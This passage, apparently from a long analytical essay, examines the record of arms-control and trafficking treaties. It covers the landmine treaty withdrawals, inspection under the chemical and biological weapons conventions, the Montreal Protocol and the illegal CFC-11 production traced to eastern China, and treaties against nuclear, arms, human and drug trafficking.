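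Powers outside the treaty have behaved very differently. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War and was among the three largest donors to mine clearance in 2024. Neither it nor China is on the Monitor's latest list of users. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Global Rift credits the treaty with making mines shameful even to governments that refused to sign. That may be partly true, but neither the United States nor China has had to defend a thousand-kilometre front in that time, and the stigma is weak if it disappears when a government wants to use mines.

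### Five countries leave

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five of its neighbours to want landmines again and withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals took effect after the required six months, on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026 respectively. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that withdrawing puts civilians at risk unnecessarily.

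President Zelensky announced on 29 June 2025 that Ukraine would withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). But a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, so Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Landmine Monitor calls the attempt unlawful. The Monitor has also found that Ukraine has been using mines, though the scale is unclear.

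The landmine treaty now has 162 parties, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga are among the newest. Lebanon is the most notable of the three because it has land borders, hostile neighbours and many mines in the ground.

The way the five countries left the treaty is some of the best evidence that it had constrained them. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers said they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", in a statement quoted on ReliefWeb. All five accepted criticism from allies and waited out the notice period, although they could have stayed in the treaty and stocked mines in secret.

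Poland and Finland are also now preparing to make landmines, which the treaty forbade. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that they plan to produce millions between them. Poland's deputy defence minister wanted "large quantities as soon as possible", according to a Reuters interview cited by Common Dreams. Overton's *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026) reports that Finland wants a million for itself. Finland had destroyed about that many after joining the treaty in 2012.

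Still, Russia's invasion of Ukraine could explain both the withdrawals and the orders for new mines. The invasion began in February 2022, but the five countries did not give notice until 2025. The treaty may have held them back for those three years, or their generals may have learned only gradually from the war how useful mines could be. No similar country outside the treaty faced the same threat, so there is no good comparison. Norway also borders Russia and has chosen to stay, so the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals.

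A sceptic could accept all this and still object that these five countries kept to the ban while they were at peace and left when they felt threatened, which is when a weapons ban matters. They would have laid few mines at home in peacetime anyway, so their membership may have saved few of their own civilians. The ban mostly limited what they could do in a crisis, and they have now removed that limit. The benefits were larger for people in countries that had been at war and stopped using mines, and the withdrawals do not undo them.

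### What the three bans show about inspection

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Permanent inspectorate | None | No permanent inspectorate |
| Major powers outside | None of the largest | None of the largest | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Stocks | 72,304 tonnes destroyed under inspection | No international check on destruction | Over 55 million mines destroyed, on members' own reports |
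| Clearest breach by a member | Syria's gas attacks | The Soviet programme | Ukraine's use of mines |
| How outsiders learned of it | Attacks, then investigations | A leak and defectors | Evidence from the battlefield |

Almost the same states joined the chemical and biological weapons conventions, but the chemical convention, the only one of the two with inspectors, has a much better record. Inspections may not be the reason. Gas is bulky, and armies were losing interest in it, while germs are easy to regrow and hide in ordinary laboratories. Those differences could explain both why the chemical convention worked better and why governments agreed to inspections for it.

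The Mine Ban Treaty shows that states sometimes destroy large stocks of weapons without inspectors. Campaigners and clearance teams can do part of an inspector's job, because mines turn up in fields and hospitals treat the victims. Members can also tolerate some uncertainty, because a neighbour's secret store of mines is unlikely to win it a war quickly. Biological weapons are different on both counts, since outsiders can't monitor them in the same way and a secret stock could decide a war quickly.

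Comparing declared and undeclared weapons under the chemical convention avoids some of these problems. Inspectors monitored the declared stocks, all of which are now gone. Syria's hidden bombs and Russia's Novichok escaped inspection and survived. But governments declare the weapons they are prepared to lose, which weakens the comparison. Inspectors may have contributed most by letting the United States and Russia each see that the other was destroying its stock.

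For biological weapons, the closest to a fair comparison is between the Soviet Union and Iraq. The Soviet Union hid an enormous programme from 1972 until defectors exposed it, while inspectors in Iraq after 1991 got an admission in four years. This comparison suggests that inspections help, but the inspectors in Iraq had far more power than any government has offered to accept under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's 2001 draft protocol would have given inspectors much less power, so Iraq's example cannot show that the protocol would have worked.

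## How did the ozone treaty cope with illegal production?

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Its members report their own figures, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air, because the gases it bans last for decades and spread around the world. In the 2010s, scientists used air samples to trace one of these gases to eastern China, where factories were secretly making it.

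Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Almost nothing destroys these gases near the ground, so over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and is then free to attack more ozone:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
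- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it settles into a more stable compound. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer leads to more skin cancer, more cataracts and poorer crops. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer that opens over Antarctica each spring.

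### How the protocol works

The original 1987 text only required rich countries to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to phase the gases out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

Members could tighten the limits quickly because the protocol lets them adjust the schedule for a listed chemical without ratifying the change. An adjustment binds every member, and a two-thirds majority can adopt one if members can't reach consensus. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

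The protocol also forbids members to trade in the listed chemicals with non-members. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer countries to trade them with. A fund created in 1990 pays poorer countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and China and India joined only after members agreed to set it up. In 2023 members promised the fund just under $1 billion, the most ever, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* reports that American delegates have since complained that this was too much.

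The protocol combines help with threats, so its record cannot settle the argument between the management and enforcement schools. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, members restricted its CFC exports, and foreign governments paid to close its factories. Russian production stopped in 2000.

### The world without the protocol

Newman, Oman and colleagues (*What would have happened to the ozone layer*, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and emissions grew by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of the ozone it had in 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell to almost nothing by 2058. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

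Using a simulation, Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 without the treaty.

The chemistry in these models is solid, but the growth rate is an assumption. At 3% a year, emissions in 2065 would be ten times those of 1987. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which about 230 scientists prepared for the protocol's members, estimates that compliance avoids 0.5–1°C of global warming by mid-century. But this compares compliance with growth of 3–3.5% a year, which the assessment calls an "extreme scenario".

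The same assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The amount of chlorine entering the stratosphere fell by 11.5% between 1993 and 2020. Recovery is clearest over Antarctica and in the upper stratosphere. Outside the polar regions, ozone in the lower stratosphere has shown no sign of recovering, and scientists do not fully understand why. The next full assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year.

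The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of how well the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around the pole kept the air cold and isolated. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

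### Would companies have stopped anyway?

Sceptics can argue that the protocol mostly required what the main producers were about to do anyway. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, studied 61 countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the protocol's limits took effect. The cuts were consistent with each country acting in its own interest, and richer and freer countries tended to cut more. They concluded that the early protocol may have been more a symbol than real cooperation.

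The United States had its own reasons to cut CFCs. It had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), used US government estimates to compare acting alone with acting under the treaty. Cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion either way. The benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, came to about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries cut too. On those figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did.

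Companies were also developing substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, nine months before the protocol took effect. But DuPont had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. Companies therefore developed substitutes partly because they expected regulation, though American regulation alone might have been enough to prompt them.

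How much this reduces the treaty's effect depends on how much would have been emitted without the treaty. The table below gives a rough calculation for 1987 to 2060. It expresses emissions as multiples of those in 1987 and assumes that the total under the treaty will be about 20 times the 1987 amount.

| Emissions without the treaty | Total, 1987–2060 | Prevented by the treaty | Share of the amount in the first row |
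|---|---|---|---|
| Grow by 3% a year | 264 | 244 | 100% |
| Grow by 1% a year | 109 | 89 | 36% |
| Stay at the 1987 level | 74 | 54 | 22% |
| Fall by half at once | 37 | 17 | 7% |

A sceptic who thinks countries would have held emissions steady without a treaty can therefore dismiss almost four-fifths of the emissions that the standard simulations say it prevented. If they would have halved emissions, the figure is 93%. (The shares of ozone saved would be different, because ozone loss speeds up sharply at high chlorine levels.)

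Even the outcome in the last row would have been bad. CFC-12, one of the most common of these gases, lasts for more than a century, so with emissions at half their 1987 level, its concentration would have kept rising for decades. Recovery required nearly every country to stop emitting these gases almost completely, including countries where demand for refrigerators was growing fast. Murdoch and Sandler's data end before most of that happened. The protocol probably did not save the world from losing two-thirds of its ozone, because people would have noticed the damage and reacted long before 2065. But without the protocol or something like it, the ozone layer probably would not be recovering by now.

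### The CFC-11 mystery

CFC-11 was mainly used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and a worldwide ban took effect in 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but shrink.

Scientists can estimate emissions of a gas from how quickly the amount in the air changes. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 2% of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, somebody must have released 55,000. If the fall then slows to 30,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have risen to about 70,000.

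Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then at about half that rate. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter.

Montzka and colleagues calculated that a change in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. But the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, which suggested new emissions in the north. Leaks from old foam could not plausibly have grown fast enough to explain these emissions, so the most likely cause was new, unreported production.

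Two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, helped narrow down the source. They recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China, and the spikes grew after 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined these readings with computer models of the weather to work out where the polluted air came from. It found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was 40 to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

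Air samples cannot show which factory or industry emitted a gas. In 2018, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, visited Chinese foam makers and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 (EIA, *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). The gas was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

The protocol's members discussed the emissions at their meeting in Quito that November and asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. Chinese authorities inspected foam companies and closed some illegal production sites, and no trade sanctions followed.

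*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that eastern China's annual CFC-11 emissions fell by about 10,000 tonnes between 2014–2017 and 2019, to about 5,000 tonnes. This was below the 2008–2012 level of 7,200 tonnes a year. Global emissions fell to about 45,000 tonnes in both 2019 and 2020, and NOAA's 2022 assessment attributes roughly 60% of that fall to eastern China, give or take 30 percentage points.

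The 2018 paper and the diplomatic pressure may have ended illegal production that was already declining. Emissions of two related chemicals, one of which is an ingredient of CFC-11, began to fall in eastern China a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 itself. Some factories may therefore have cut production before anyone published the discovery, perhaps because of China's wider crackdown on pollution.

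The illegal production will delay ozone recovery by up to three years over the poles and about one year globally. Buildings and appliances in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more of the gas than they did before 2013, and it will leak out over decades.

### A breach or a failure?

In 2018, it was fair to say that factories were breaking the world's most successful environmental treaty. The data show a serious breach, but they look very different from what a collapse of the treaty would have produced.

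| | What happened | What a failed treaty would have looked like |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the air | Kept falling, at about half the earlier rate | Rising |
| Size of the increase | About 13,000 tonnes a year, against emissions of some 350,000 in the late 1980s | Emissions climbing back towards their old peak |
| Location | Mostly one region, as far as anyone could trace it, while other monitored regions declined | Many countries at once |
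| Behaviour of producers | Secret production | Open production and sales |
| Response | China closed plants, and emissions fell | Governments disputed the data, did nothing or left |

Some manufacturers still wanted CFC-11, and the ban forced them to hide. This also weakens the sceptics' argument that better substitutes had made CFCs obsolete, because nobody would then have bothered to run illegal factories.

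One reason for pessimism is that the cheating went on for about five years before anyone reported it, and tracing it took some luck, because the Korean and Japanese stations happened to be downwind. Many other parts of the world have no station close enough to pick up such plumes, and scientists never located the source of much of the remaining increase. NOAA's assessment concludes that scientists cannot tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

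### What scientists still cannot explain

CFC-11 is one of several gases whose emissions do not match the official figures. Five less common CFCs, also banned, increased from a combined 16.0 parts per trillion in the air in 2016 to 17.2 in 2020. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, another banned ozone destroyer, were about 44,000 tonnes in 2020, and its concentration is falling more slowly than expected.

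The largest discrepancy concerns HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. It does little harm to ozone but is a powerful greenhouse gas, and members added it and similar gases to the protocol in 2016. Measurements implied emissions of 17,200 tonnes in 2019, but official reports and other factory data implied only 2,200. EIA says emissions have since fallen but remain well above the reported figures.

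Some of the unexplained gas probably comes from legal production. The protocol exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that these emissions are now delaying recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that such leaks and space debris could delay it by up to a decade. In November 2025, members postponed a decision on the exemption, according to IISD, a think tank that follows the talks.

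This problem differs from cheating because a company can comply fully and still damage the ozone layer. Members could fix it by changing the rule, but they also need to be able to measure the result. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track the layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. If the network keeps shrinking, a future case like CFC-11 could last much longer, and the official figures would look better because they would miss some of the emissions.

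### Why a weapon would be harder

Governments had an unusually easy problem to solve because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could profit from selling the substitutes. Rich countries also gained from cutting their own emissions whatever others did, and they could afford to pay poorer countries to do the same.

Nitrous oxide shows how much these advantages mattered. It also destroys ozone, and human emissions of it in 2020 did more than twice as much damage as that year's emissions of all CFCs. But much of it comes from fertiliser used on millions of farms, and fertiliser has no simple substitute. The governments that eliminated nearly all CFC production have never added nitrous oxide to the protocol's list of controlled substances.

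A treaty banning a weapon would lack most of the ozone treaty's advantages. A country that gives up a weapon may be at the mercy of a neighbour that secretly keeps making it, a danger that doesn't arise with CFCs. The best substitute for a banned weapon is often another weapon. Trade restrictions are also less persuasive to a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

Weapons violations are also harder to detect than illegal CFC production. An air sample taken in Japan can show that someone in China is making CFC-11 without revealing anything about Chinese defences, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described hardly arises. Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel, since instruments abroad can detect the shock and radioactive traces of a test, but by then the country has usually already built a bomb. A laboratory growing anthrax need not release anything.

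Governments also had time to respond because the damage to the ozone layer built up slowly. Roughly seven years of illegal production delayed global recovery by about one year, so members could spend months checking the data and talking to China before the harm became much worse. By contrast, a secret weapons programme could produce an arsenal in seven years.

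## Have treaties reduced trafficking?

The Chinese factories that secretly made CFC-11 were private businesses, so the Montreal Protocol could stop them only through the Chinese authorities. Treaties against trafficking nearly always have to rely on governments in this way. When a government breaks a weapons treaty it has joined, other states can threaten it or ask to inspect its sites. That is harder to do with smugglers, who aren't parties to the treaty and usually can't be found easily.

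These treaties oblige governments to pass laws, which police, customs officers and courts then have to apply. Suppose a treaty prompts half of all countries to pass a law they would not otherwise have passed, half of those countries enforce it, and enforcement cuts trafficking there by a fifth. If every country started with the same amount of trafficking, the world total would fall by 5%. The treaty would look very successful if judged by the number of new laws, even though the fall in the number of victims might be too small to notice.

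Arrests also achieve less than they seem to when customers still want to buy, because removing a dealer temporarily raises the price, which attracts another dealer. Weapons programmes are different, since a president who gives one up usually has no competitor waiting to take it over.

### Nuclear material

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980) requires members to guard nuclear material during international transport and to make stealing it a crime. An amendment that took effect in 2016 also requires them to guard it at civilian sites. Countries can report lost, stolen or smuggled material to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which covers incidents since 1993.

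Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025. About 68% were probably unrelated to trafficking or malicious use. Many of these involved something like a radioactive source that ended up in scrap metal. In another 24%, the intent was unclear. The remaining 359 incidents, or nearly 8%, probably did involve trafficking or malicious use. Only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium.

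The yearly total of reported incidents has fluctuated around 180 since 2007. It jumped from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, which the IAEA attributed to countries reporting older incidents late, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. Better detection equipment can also raise the count. A rise between 2003 and 2005 coincided with the installation of radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards (IAEA, 2019).

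Late reports can also create a false decline. The IAEA classed six incidents from 2023 as likely trafficking or malicious use (IAEA, 2024) and only three from 2024 (IAEA, 2025), compared with a long-run average of 11 a year. But countries' reports raised the total number of such incidents in the database from 285 at the end of 2018 to 359 at the end of 2025, which is also about 11 a year. The counts for the latest years are probably low because investigations take time.

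Seizures of material that could be used in a nuclear bomb are rare. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts nearly 20 known cases of unauthorised possession of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The combined weight was almost 20 kilograms, less than the IAEA's 25-kilogram benchmark for one bomb. The last seizure of a kilogram or more was in 1994.

Recent arrests show that "trafficking" covers a wide range of cases. In October 2026 Georgia detained a man who planned to sell uranium-238 for $700,000, according to Reuters' *Georgia arrests man over attempted $700,000 uranium sale* (2026). Uranium-238 is the most common form of uranium and ordinarily can't be used on its own in a bomb. The same week, a Massachusetts man admitted importing plutonium from Russia. He had sold samples through a business called Collect The Periodic Table, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts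 Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Importing and Selling Plutonium From Russia* (2026).

In a more worrying case, Takeshi Ebisawa conspired to traffic uranium and weapons-grade plutonium out of Myanmar. A laboratory confirmed that the samples were real, and a New York judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in March 2026, as the IRS's *Foreign national sentenced to 20 years in prison* (2026) reports. KEYT reports that American drug agents had invented his customer, whom he believed to be an Iranian general. Somebody therefore had plutonium to sell, but we can't tell from this case how many real buyers there are.

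The amount of material seized is a minimum for how much has escaped. Laboratories can sometimes tell whether separate batches are related. Tests suggest that highly enriched uranium seized in Bulgaria in 1999, France in 2001 and Moldova in 2011 came from the same stock, so there may be more of it somewhere. But seizures can't show how much gets through. The lack of kilogram-scale seizures since 1994 could mean that stores are better guarded or that smugglers are more careful, and smugglers caught selling to undercover police are unlikely to be the most competent. The IAEA says nobody knows how many sales have succeeded.

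Evidence about supply is more useful. In the early 1990s about 50 countries held at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material, and only 22 do now. The United States paid for much of the removal, and for fences, alarms and record-keeping in the former Soviet Union. These changes have very likely reduced the risk of theft, though American funding probably contributed more than the convention did.

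### The Khan network

The IAEA's counts hardly include the most damaging nuclear trafficking on record, because it involved mainly machines and drawings. A. Q. Khan built a secret chain of suppliers to get centrifuge technology for Pakistan's bomb, then used the same channels to sell to Iran, North Korea and Libya. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, the sales ran from the late 1980s until Khan's forced retirement in 2001, and included centrifuge blueprints that North Korea got in exchange for missile technology.

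Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* explains how Khan's network got around export controls. It shipped sensitive parts to places with weak export laws, such as Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa, using papers that named a false end user, and then secretly sent the parts on. In Pakistan, Khan hardly needed to evade the law. NTI quotes an aide close to President Musharraf who said Khan had "a complete blank check". A treaty that relies on national police is of little use against a man the government trusts to run its bomb programme, and Pakistan had not joined the NPT anyway.

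Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network's help. Intelligence work, more than routine customs checks, exposed the trade. The CIA infiltrated a Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts, which led to the seizure of a shipment to Libya aboard the *BBC China* in October 2003.

Two new controls date from this period. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, countries cooperate to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. The United States launched it in May 2003, before the seizure, although The Dispatch (2021) describes it as a response to the Khan revelations. The Wilson Center counts the seizure as one of the initiative's operations. The second control, Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, also requires every state to control exports of weapons-related goods, but it set no fixed penalty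 for states that fail to do so.

Most of the people involved received light punishment or none. In the first years after the network's exposure, about fifteen people in eight countries faced charges, and the sentences for those convicted ranged from a fine to seven years in prison. Pakistan questioned about twenty of Khan's associates and prosecuted none. Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* reports on a 2007 study that found parts of the supply network were still active and Iran had approached some of the same people and firms. No private supplier on Khan's scale has come to light since then, which is only mildly encouraging because Khan sold nuclear technology for more than a decade before anyone stopped him.

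### Small arms

Most trafficked guns start out legal and are then stolen, resold or shipped to the wrong place. This is called diversion, and the Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, requires its members to take measures against it. The treaty bans transferring arms that a state knows would be used in atrocities, and requires governments to assess each proposed export for an "overriding risk" of serious abuse (Common Dreams, 2014). It does not define "overriding", and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that states interpret the threshold differently.

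In *The Arms Trade Treaty*, Wood (2023) interviewed officials and reviewed documents to examine the treaty's effect on eight unnamed members. Three less developed countries that depended on imported arms had clearly strengthened their controls since 2014, as had two countries in the middle of the development rankings. The other three, rich countries with large arms industries, had changed little because most of them already had well-established systems.

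This is reasonable evidence that the treaty improved some countries' laws and institutions. However, the officials were partly judging their own governments, and the study didn't compare members with non-members. It also measured controls, not the weapons that crossed borders. The countries that changed most were mainly buyers and transit routes, so the treaty seems to have had the least effect on the governments that decide whether to export.

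The United States, Russia and India are outside the Arms Trade Treaty, as Impakter notes. The United States withdrew its signature in 2019. China joined in 2020, but *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Bromund and Mosley, 2023) argues that China wanted praise and never intended to change what it sells. Governments that already respected human rights have also been more likely to ratify, which creates a selection effect.

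Courts have sometimes given the treaty more force than diplomats have. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court relied partly on it when ordering the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. Parts could still reach Israel through the United States, so the order may have rerouted some shipments rather than stopped them. In 2025 the Dutch supreme court ruled that the government, not the judges, had to reassess the licence.

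Researchers don't know whether the treaty has reduced trafficking in small arms. Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls*, report that there is no single global data set on seized weapons and that the size of the illicit trade is hard to estimate. They found that 157 states described their controls at least once between 2014 and 2024. Many had laws and a responsible authority but said little about how they enforced the rules. Traffickers routinely undermine the Security Council's arms embargoes.

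A better study would use difference in differences to compare members' and outsiders' sales to the same abusive governments before and after the treaty. Members have had to report their arms imports and exports every year since 2015, which should have made this possible. But several major exporters and importers do not report consistently or publicly. In its account of a treaty meeting a decade later, the Stimson Center described "declining reporting trends" and hardly any discussion of actual arms transfers.

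### People

The UN protocol of 2000 defines trafficking in persons by an act (such as recruiting, moving or harbouring someone), a means (such as force, fraud or abuse of power) and a purpose (exploitation). If the victim is a child, prosecutors don't have to prove the means. Members must make trafficking a crime, but often need only "consider" providing victims with housing, counselling or medical care.

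Many more countries have passed laws against trafficking since then. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) counted 33 countries with a law against most forms of trafficking in 2003 and 158 in 2016. Cho, Dreher and Neumayer (2014) scored up to 177 countries from 2000 to 2010 on how well they prosecuted traffickers, protected victims and prevented the crime. They gave each country one to five points in each area, for a total of 3 to 15. Scores were lower in corrupt countries and higher where governments respected women's rights. They also found some evidence that countries followed one another's policies.

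Cho and Vadlamannati (2012) used these scores to test the protocol. They found that ratification had its clearest effect on prevention and little or none on protecting victims, which fits the soft wording. American pressure may also explain some of the new laws. Since 2001 the United States has graded other countries' efforts in annual reports, and it can withhold aid from those with the worst grades. Kelley and Simmons (2015) found that countries were more likely to criminalise trafficking once these reports covered them, and more likely still after a poor grade. As with nuclear weapons, it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from that of American power.

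The index measures what governments do, so a country can score 15 while trafficking there increases. Victim counts are the obvious measure of harm, but they include only the victims governments find. According to UN Information Service (2024), countries detected 25% more victims in 2022 than in 2019. The number of detected forced labour victims rose by 47%, and the number of detected child victims by 31%. Presenting these figures, the head of UNODC said both trafficking and the ability to identify it were returning to previous rates after the pandemic. The figures alone cannot show how much each contributed to the increase.

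The number of detected victims fell by 11% in 2020, the first drop in 20 years, but it is similarly unclear how much of this was a fall in trafficking. Reuters' *COVID-19 cut known human trafficking, but Ukraine war a risk* (2023) attributed it to the pandemic reducing both policing and opportunities for trafficking. Convictions fell by 27%, speeding up a decline that had begun in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Crises hindering victim identification* (2023). There were therefore about 18% fewer convictions per detected victim, which is more likely to reflect court closures than a fall in trafficking.

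Researchers can estimate the number of undetected victims from the overlap between separate lists. Suppose the police know of 200 victims, a charity knows of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The police have then found 30 of the charity's 150, or a fifth. If they have also found a fifth of all victims, there are about 1,000:

Total ≈ (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

The British government used a version of this method that combines several lists to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims in 2013, when the authorities knew of 2,744. But the simple two-list version assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. If the police start sending victims to the charity and the overlap grows to 60, the estimate drops to 500 even though no one has been freed. Comparing estimates from different years can therefore be misleading even when each one was reasonable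 at the time.

Global estimates are even less reliable. The campaign group Walk Free put the number of people in modern slavery at 29.8 million in 2013, 35.8 million in 2014 and 45.8 million in 2016. It then worked with the International Labour Organization on a new estimate for 2016, which was 40.3 million. The estimates changed largely because of new surveys, new definitions and different ways of filling in countries without data, so they don't show whether slavery grew or shrank. The 40.3 million also includes 15 million people in forced marriages, many of whom the trafficking protocol would not cover.

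### Drugs

Three UN conventions, agreed in 1961, 1971 and 1988, require members to restrict listed drugs to medical and scientific use and to punish trafficking. Nearly every country has joined, but the drug market has still grown. About 331 million people used drugs in 2024, 34% more than a decade earlier, although officials at the launch of this year's World Drug Report said that better data and population growth explain part of the increase (United Nations, 2026). The share of people aged 15 to 64 who use drugs rose by about 19%, from 5.2% to 6.2% (APP, *New UN report reveals record growth in global trade in illicit drugs*, 2026).

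The cocaine trade has grown fastest. Dawn reports that production reached 3,708 tons in 2023, more than four times the amount ten years earlier, when it was at a low. The number of users rose much less, from 17 million to 25 million. Police seized a record 2,275 tons, but this can't be compared directly with production, because seizures include diluted cocaine and production estimates refer to the pure drug.

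Prices suggest that enforcement did not make drugs scarcer over time. Werb and colleagues (2013) found that American cocaine and heroin prices fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2007, after adjusting for inflation and purity. Average purity rose by 11% for cocaine and 60% for heroin. If police had been reducing supply, dealers would probably have charged more for less pure drugs.

A successful crackdown in one place often moves the trade somewhere else. Between 1995 and 1999, Peru and Bolivia cut the land under coca, the plant that cocaine comes from, while cultivation in Colombia tripled:

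| Hectares of coca | 1995 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 115,300 | 38,700 |
| Bolivia | 48,600 | 21,800 |
| Colombia | 50,900 | 160,100 |
| Total | 214,800 | 220,600 |

Not every new field in Colombia replaced one in Peru, but looking at Peru alone would have made the treaties seem very successful. Smuggling routes move as well. UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) reports that cocaine seizures in western and central Europe rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, and that traffickers have since been shifting from the big North Sea ports to smaller ones, where they may face fewer checks.

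Banning one drug can also move the trade to another. Chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result until governments ban that too. UNODC (2026) counted 755 such substances on the market in 2024, including 118 that had not appeared before.

Afghanistan may soon show how harmful this kind of displacement can be. Opium production there fell by 95% in 2023 after the Taliban banned it, and increases elsewhere have been far too small to make up the difference. UN officials expect existing stocks to last until the end of 2026. They fear that nitazenes, synthetic opioids often stronger than fentanyl, will replace heroin. Nitazenes have already killed hundreds of people in western and central Europe. The ban shows that a government with firm control of its territory can cut supply drastically, but the Taliban did not impose it to carry out the UN conventions.

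Defenders of drug control argue that drug use would be much higher without it. More than two billion people drink alcohol, which is legal in most countries, compared with 331 million who use all illegal drugs combined. Culture and price each explain some of that gap. Jeffrey Miron, an economist who opposes prohibition, estimated in 2003 that cocaine cost 2 to 4 times as much as it would in a legal market, and heroin 6 to 19 times as much. Higher prices should discourage at least some people from starting. UNODC also notes that world opium production fell from about 41,600 tonnes in 1906–07, when international drug control was just beginning, to under 9,000 tonnes a century later. Most of that fall happened in China, where the Communist government crushed the trade in the 1950s.

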